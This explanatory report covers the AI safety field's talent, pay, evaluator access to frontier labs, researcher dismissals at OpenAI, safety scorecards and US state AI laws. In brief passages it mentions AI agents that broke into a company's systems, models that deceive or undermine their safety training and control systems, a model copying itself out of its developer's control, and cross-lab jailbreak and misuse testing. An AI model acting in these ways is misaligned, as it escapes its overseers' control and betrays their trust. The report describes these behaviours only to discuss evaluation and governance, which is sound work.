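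Coding agents have made this worse for beginners because they can now do much of the routine work that junior researchers used to learn on. People still have to decide which experiments to run and whether the results make sense. Kidd expected managers to become the most sought-after group within a year or two.

According to Zurek, the field is now short of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, and it still needs security experts. In one analysis that Zurek cites, nearly half of the posts at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills. An advert for a general management job may attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have both the experience and the knowledge of AI safety that the employer wants. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on publications from MATS and Coefficient Giving.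 There is much less evidence about what policy organisations need.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that most fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, and that mid-career professionals struggle to get in. A manager with fifteen years' experience and two children, for example, is unlikely to move to Berkeley for three months on a stipend. MATS has at least added a track for founders and people who want to build up the field.

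Hobbhahn's argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. A new organisation for five junior researchers also needs a leader, an operations manager and a grantmaker's time, all of which are scarce. Founding one still makes sense when it brings in experienced people from outside the field, or lets someone who could lead a team do so.

### What employers can offer

AI companies can pay experienced people far more than most of their competitors can. The figures below are for different jobs, so the comparison is rough.

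| Employer | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares | Base salary for staff software engineers, August 2026 |
| METR | Over $300,000 for most roles | Kidd's estimate, January 2026 |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 to $170,000 | Kidd's estimate for research scientists, January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 | Adverts for research scientists, 2025 |
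| US federal government | Up to just under $200,000 | Ceiling of the ordinary pay scale, 2026 |

The Anthropic salaries come from *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Kidd thought that safety researchers at frontier companies earned no less than their colleagues, and guessed that many at mid-level or above earned more than a million dollars a year including shares. Pay at nonprofits varies a good deal. BlueDot advertised for a head of product on the 80,000 Hours job board at $100,000 to $300,000.

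METR can come close to Anthropic's base salaries but has no shares to offer. Government institutes can't match the salaries or offer shares, so they have to attract people with things like access to officials and unreleased models.

High pay also makes it harder for a company to know why people want to join. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up building AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. But Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews, and a well-coached candidate will know which answer the company wants to hear.

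Computing power is less of an obstacle for nonprofits than it might seem. When MATS allowed each fellow $12,000 for computing, most spent far less and almost nobody ran out, according to Kidd. The allowance for the winter 2027 programme is $24,000. This is enough for many experiments on public models, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model or test how a safety method works on one. Researchers who need to do either have to join a company or get its permission. The UK AI Security Institute is in between, since it can use Britain's public supercomputers and companies let it test models before release.

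### When charities train people and companies hire them

The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s that employers are reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a trained worker can take those skills to a rival. In AI safety, charities solve this problem by paying for the training. Coefficient Giving gave MATS nearly $40 million in 2025, which would come to about $110,000 per fellow if it covered one year of three cohorts. A company that hires one of these fellows pays none of this and can use the savings to outbid the nonprofits.

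BlueDot Impact counts it as a success when one of its trainees joins an AI company. Its *Startup studio* describes BlueDot's work as placing promising people at AI companies, governments and nonprofits, and says the field needs to grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. Companies decide how to train and release the most capable models, so anyone who thinks their safety teams can make AI safer will want well-trained people on them. Subsidising that training could still be wasteful, because Anthropic can easily afford to train its own staff.

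METR loses a possible recruit whenever a good fellow joins a company. People who think frontier companies are making disaster more likely see a greater loss, because charitable money has helped such a company. A safety researcher can also move to a different team without changing employer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni of the first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% described their work as alignment or control research. Three said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful, and two of those three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. These numbers are small and old, but no newer survey shows how many people have moved into capabilities work.

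In April 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Epoch had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, and critics complained that donors worried about AI had helped build the careers of people who now wanted to speed it up.

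The founders of Mechanize had not hidden their views. A month earlier, Erdil and Barnett had argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work, and the founders expected this to make people much richer. Epoch hired people to measure AI progress accurately, and they can do that without fearing it. If a funder insisted on shared beliefs, outsiders would find Epoch's forecasts less credible. In practice, other organisations may become more careful about what they tell Epoch and similar groups before publication.

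A move to Mechanize is a clearer loss to AI safety than a fellow's move to Anthropic's alignment team, because nobody at Mechanize can claim that safety research is the main purpose of the job. But Mechanize is only one case, so it provides little evidence of how often people leave safety work to build more capable AI.

### Whether to leave a frontier company

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, criticised both the company and OpenAI, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public attention to AI risk surged. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it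 slowed down when necessary.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which told others to follow the people who had already left. Bengio founded LawZero, which could employ some of those who leave. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the reasons it gave.

People who leave a company can speak more freely, and their skills no longer help it. If they join an evaluator, they bring knowledge of how companies work that an outsider would take years to acquire. Their departure also makes it harder for the company to recruit by pointing to its respected safety researchers.

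People who stay at an AI company can change how it trains its models and object before it makes a mistake. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite warning of extinction. The employees who signed the 2026 letter on preparing for a slowdown were more persuasive partly because they still worked at the leading companies. If the most worried people all leave, nobody may be left to write an honest safety report or tell a regulator what a company has done.

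Whether a safety researcher does more good at an AI company or elsewhere depends a lot on who would replace them. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher at a company might do 3 units of good through safety work and 2 units of harm by speeding up AI, while the same researcher would do 1.5 units of good elsewhere.

- If the company does not replace them, leaving loses 3 units, avoids 2 and gains 1.5. The world is better off by 0.5.
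- If the company hires someone who does the same harm but only 1 unit of good, leaving loses 3 units and gains 1 + 1.5. The world is worse off by 0.5.

With these numbers, the researcher should leave only if the chance of being replaced is below one half. A junior researcher at Anthropic is probably easy to replace because many people apply. Senior researchers are much harder to replace because they are scarce everywhere. This strengthens the case for them to leave, and it also gives the company more reason to listen to them while they stay.

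A mass departure would also differ from a single resignation. Even if Karnofsky is right that it would barely slow AI progress, a company that lost half its senior safety staff in a month could not replace them all quickly, and the public would notice. Following Bengio's call could therefore be wise for a large group but not for one member acting alone. Nobody has yet organised a collective departure, for example by asking people to pledge to leave once a certain number of colleagues have made the same pledge.

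Pay makes it harder to judge decisions to stay at an AI company or leave it. Someone who stays may honestly believe they can do more good inside the company, while also earning several times what a nonprofit would pay. Those who resign give up part of that income, which is evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right.

### Close networks and shared opinions

People often move between these organisations through personal contacts. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a single community that grew out of effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety, and examine how its ideas spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing knowledge support each other, because forums and career advisers attract newcomers,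 some of whom write the papers and forecasts that later newcomers read. Members have since taken jobs in the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

The study does not examine parallel communities in any depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closely knit than other young fields. MATS's own data suggest that contacts matter. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicts selection better than any other kind of reference. This may be because such referees know more about what the work requires, but either way, applicants who already know people in the field have an advantage.

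These ties make some kinds of cooperation easier. Mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all take part in MATS, even though their employers compete for its graduates. Fellows who shared a house and now work at rival organisations can ask each other about failed experiments that neither organisation will publish. Zald and McCarthy found similar benefits from shared members in older movements.

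The same ties could also spread mistakes. If thousands of people take the same introductory course, a weak argument in it may go unchallenged for years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths, as well as its drawbacks, by building its own intellectual world outside universities. One strength is having to convince reviewers who do not already share the field's concerns.

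Shared training has not produced agreement about strategy. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and disagreed about whether it was behaving responsibly, while the founders of Mechanize spent years among people who feared what the founders now want to build. MATS also gives little weight to broad knowledge of AI safety when selecting fellows, because many mentors care more about research skill. People with shared training are more likely to agree on assumptions they rarely debate, such as which risks matter most or whose judgement to trust.

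A survey could test this by asking fellows the same questions before and after a programme and comparing their answers with those of researchers who entered the field through ordinary university jobs. Experienced recruits from other professions would probably bring more new ideas than another large class of graduates. Policy fellowships may help too, since a Horizon fellow can spend up to two years working with officials and congressional staff who have never read the field's forums.

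## Shared research, testing and standards

People who trained together often end up working in the same building. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that grew out of Redwood Research, has hosted staff from Redwood, METR and other groups, as well as visiting researchers. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has done the same since 2023 for Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several training programmes. Tenants give up some privacy and pay rent, or find a donor to pay it. In return, their staff can get advice on unfinished experiments from people outside their team, and small groups do not have to run their own offices.

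AI safety organisations that share an office have to agree on very little and can follow different strategies. It is hard to say how much research comes from sharing an office, because many of them would talk to each other anyway.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to pay for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached £27 million and announced its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

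A company that contributes gets research on problems it will have to solve anyway, done by mathematicians and computer scientists it might never have hired. The institute gets a bigger budget, and applicants can reach several funders with one proposal. The funders had to accept a common research agenda and let the institute run the selection. This was probably easy, because the agenda is broad, the results are public, and the sums are small for the companies. The whole fund is about $36 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving gave to Redwood Research alone in 2025.

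### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published the results together. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of their models' usual safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

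Anthropic put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many turns of conversation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic wanted to compare findings because such scenarios can vary in too many ways for one team to explore them all. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

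A company's own tests may favour its own models, because the company has spent months fixing the failures those tests reveal. Anthropic's finding about o3 is therefore more convincing than one that favoured Claude would have been.

The exercise took some staff time at each company and exposed both to possible embarrassment, but neither had to show the other an unreleased model or explain how it trained one. The companies were not on friendly terms. At the start of August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

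### What evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators need more from a company than a rival's testers did, because they want to examine models and records that are not public. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes had helped to check key risks. Outside assessors of o3 received early versions and the final release candidates.

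The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further, but under tighter terms. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents had done and thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had broken into its systems, or its plans to prevent another attack. They took no payment and reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

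In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives people, since users could protect themselves better if they knew.

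By then Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same on 12 September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings.

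Transluce describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and pays for the computing, but not for their work.

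Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version and can also hear complaints about access. Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the systems that control them.

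Transluce says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many other safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily.

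### Can evaluators hold out for better terms?

OpenAI avoided an open contest between evaluators this time by taking on four groups at once and giving them different work. Evaluators may still face pressure to accept poor terms later. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating access for that assessment while writing its first report.

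Evaluators can also undercut each other on price without meaning to. Apollo usually charges companies a market rate, while METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack for free and Transluce will take no payment for its pilot. Working for free gives an evaluator one less reason to please the company, but it also makes it harder for evaluators that depend on fees to compete.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare what each one could see and what it had to leave out.

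It is much easier for evaluators to agree on how to describe their terms of access than to agree to refuse bad ones. No evaluator has to turn down access that a rival would accept, so there is less temptation to break the agreement. But disclosure improves the terms only if somebody objects to what it reveals. An evaluator on its own can do little except complain or withdraw. A customer or regulator could refuse to rely on an assessment done under poor conditions, and some laws now require audits.

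### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Cooperation of this kind also depends on employees who are willing to talk to outsiders. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang from its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

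OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said it had reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It said in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

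The researchers replied in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted when she asked them to remove that access.

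Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor what AI models are doing. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

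The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may partly describe the same events. A message to METR could have been a normal part of his job and still have contained something company rules required him to leave out. Outsiders cannot judge this because they have seen neither the messages nor the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Companies often have good reasons not to publish details of alleged staff misconduct, but OpenAI could show the evidence to someone independent and let them publish a conclusion.

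The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI continued working with METR, naming it as one of its embedded assessors less than six weeks after the letter. The new programme gives less access than Altman had promised, but no public evidence links this to the dismissals.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong has good reason to tell METR as little as possible. It would help to have clear written rules about what staff may share with each evaluator, and to protect anyone who follows them.

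### Several scorecards for the same companies

Some groups avoid the problem of access by grading companies mainly on what the companies publish. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade each company on matters such as how it assesses risks, what harm its current models do and whether it has a plan for controlling much more capable ones. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies identify, analyse and manage risks. Both organisations published results in July 2025.

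| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Both graders put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Readers can look up which questions caused the difference, so having several graders provides some check on each. But their agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on the same company documents. If a company published an excellent policy and ignored it, both might give it too high a mark.

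The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies, which brings in information they have not published. However, a company can decline to answer, and a truthful answer may leave out a lot. For example, OpenAI's list of outside testers for o3 shows that testing took place, but readers also need to know how long the testers had and what they could publish.

Companies can quote whichever grade suits them, though this would not have helped much in 2025, when the best marks were a C+ and 35%. A company might do better by pointing to a scorecard that measures something else. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, awards a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how websites can opt out. This information is useful to website owners but has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

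A company can stop working with a harsh evaluator, but it has less power over graders, who can still read its website. Several scorecards are therefore probably better than one, as long as readers do not average them as if they measured the same thing.

### Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together

Most of the joint work described so far is among people worried about severe risks. They collaborate much less with researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers with whom.

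The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. It classed papers as pure safety (2,874) or pure ethics (2,959) if all their keywords came from one list, and as mixed (609) otherwise. It classed authors the same way, using all their papers together, and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

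In one study, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. For each collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If the same authors had chosen their partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have been within one group.

This figure probably exaggerates the separation. The paper's percentages for safety, ethics and the two combined are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51% of those with two or more papers. Many of them may not really work in both fields, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed. But leaving them out also removes everyone who does work in both, which makes the gap look wider.

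The gap is smaller on another of the study's measures. Two authors are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. Of all pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are somewhat less connected than chance would predict.

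The study also warns that the connections depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence therefore seems to come from a general pattern in research, where a few people have many co-authors.

The sample leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety organisations publish much of their work, so it represents academic researchers better than groups like METR or Redwood. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference sessions, and tests that check whether a model is both fair and hard to misuse. Such projects would have to overcome some mutual suspicion, because some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers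 find ethics research too vague to act on.

### Shared aims or low costs

Technical work looks more cooperative than political work. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff, yet they have tested each other's models and pay into the same research fund. Anthropic and MIRI seem less likely to run a joint campaign about whether anyone should train frontier models. Groups that disagree about policy can still use the same research result, but a bill has to set rules for what companies may do.

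But most of this cooperation required little sacrifice. Political groups also cooperate when they have to give up little, for instance by signing the same declaration. Technical cooperation becomes difficult when it requires a greater sacrifice. OpenAI let a rival test models that were already public, but it will not let Transluce publish anything about its internal models.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a company that slows down or keeps staff ready for an emergency pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who would all have preferred to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know how close they were to disaster.

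Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and governments file plans in advance for particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. A public body would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies would give up more by filing these plans than by exchanging test results, because promising to act in a certain way leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

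Organisations therefore seem to cooperate more because it requires little of them than because they share aims. Safety and ethics researchers both want AI that does not harm people, but few of them have written papers together. Shared aims still matter in some cases, such as METR and Redwood's unpaid work at OpenAI. A company would provide better evidence of shared aims if it let an evaluator publish findings about an unreleased model, knowing that the findings might delay the launch.

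## Joint work on laws and elections

California's attempts to regulate frontier AI show how much AI safety groups will give up to get a law passed, and how many other groups they need on their side.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics could train useful models without venture capital. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based largely on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, reports that someone apparently made a deal to combine the group's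 proposals with those of AI safety advocates in one bill.

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer whose model did serious harm could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

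Most of the bill's supporters were not AI safety groups. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* lists five unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and over 120 employees of frontier AI companies. These supporters had different reasons. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, complained that some of the Hollywood actors who backed it did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Their views did not stop them from helping, because the coalition's members had to agree only on the bill.

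OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It still worried about how the state would run the compulsory audits, and about the attorney general's power to go to court before a model had done any harm.

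The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A post on Astral Codex Ten disputes that this was his real reason, since the bill's opponents had wanted guarantees that it would apply only to big companies. The post suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who later helped fund Leading the Future. This explanation comes from the losing side and is hard to test. Newsom was also under pressure from senior Democrats, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

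### What the sponsors gave up in SB 53

After the veto, some supporters talked about returning with a much broader bill. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and AI ethics groups behind one large package. Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much closer to Ball's suggestion. Newsom had asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models, and Wiener based the bill on their recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund.

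| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | Clearer responsibility for foreseeable misuse | Nothing new |
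| Companies covered | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow the safety framework it publishes.

The bill was stronger until its last few weeks in the legislature. An earlier version required annual audits from 2030, a date the same Assembly committee said was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. In August and September 2025 legislators dropped the audits, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside evaluator who finds something alarming at a company.

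Another late change concerned model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The July draft would have required a company to report the theft of its weights if this could lead to safety risks. The law now requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested each amendment, and the office said it was unable to answer (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

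### How the companies responded

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last big round of cuts. It had also given Wiener's office technical help. In the endorsement, Anthropic criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" and praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure.

This is hard to reconcile with the letter Anthropic had sent a year earlier. The company warned that if a law required only transparency, developers could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies that break their own promises, but it adds no liability and sets no minimum for what they must promise. Anthropic may have decided to support the best bill that Newsom would sign. But the bill was also easy to support because, as Anthropic noted, it would formalise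 what the company and many of its competitors already did. Anthropic did ask for later improvements, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta both responded politely. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that trade groups whose members included some of the big AI companies had urged him to veto it. A company can therefore sound cooperative in public while helping to fund opposition to the same bill.

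### Supporters who thought the law too weak

More than fifty organisations registered support for SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project, Common Sense Media and several unions. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI are not on the list, although a group can favour a bill without registering.

Some of the supporters criticised the result. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said the theft of model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" even before anyone was hurt, and preferred New York's bill on this point. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* called the law a good first step but a poor model for the whole country. The law allows a company to publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, and does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it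 finds in a model it has already released. California can also amend its law fairly easily, while Congress might take years to fix a weak one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 1047 would have scored higher than SB 53 on several principles, including safety and accountability.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project defended SB 53 as "evidence-generating policy" that would show legislators what to regulate next. The defence is reasonable if later laws are stronger. Michael Dickens found that weak laws had usually led to stronger ones in other fields. The next two states provide an early test of whether the same is true of AI.

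New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The law that takes effect in January 2027 is weaker, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

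Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Illinois adopted the audits less than a year after California's sponsors lost them, with a start date two years earlier than the one dropped in California. This is only one case, and New York moved the other way, but it suggests that the sponsors' concession in California did not settle whether other states would require audits.

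### The alliance against preemption

Federal law could override all these laws, which is called preemption. Industry groups want this because one federal rule would replace fifty possible state ones. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz promoted a provision in the Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A later version tied the ban to $42 billion in broadband funding, so a state that kept its AI laws could have lost funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

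The provision threatened laws on many subjects besides catastrophic risk. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie mentions children's online safety, protections for artists and rules for consumers. The opposition was similarly broad. More than 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against the ban, and 40 state attorneys general called it "irresponsible" in another letter, quoted by StateScoop. Public Citizen counted more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents, along with faith leaders and conservative governors. According to The Dallas Express, unions and child-safety groups pressured Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it.

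On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because many will join the winning side once the result is clear. Even Cruz voted to remove it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that Cruz blamed China, Newsom and left-wing groups for the defeat, and that he did not mention the many Republican officials who had also opposed the ban.

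AI safety groups were a small part of this alliance and could not have won without it. The alliance was also unusually easy to form, because to block preemption its members only had to agree that states should be free to make laws, including laws that some of them would hate. A Republican attorney general, a teachers' union and a group worried about extinction could all agree on that, but to pass a law they would have had to agree on what it should require.

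The threat to state AI laws soon returned. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said that the federal government should lead in governing the national AI market and that talks with Congress were encouraging. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also needed Congress to act. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), an article in the Arizona Capitol Times, reported that by August 2026 he was pressing for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws.

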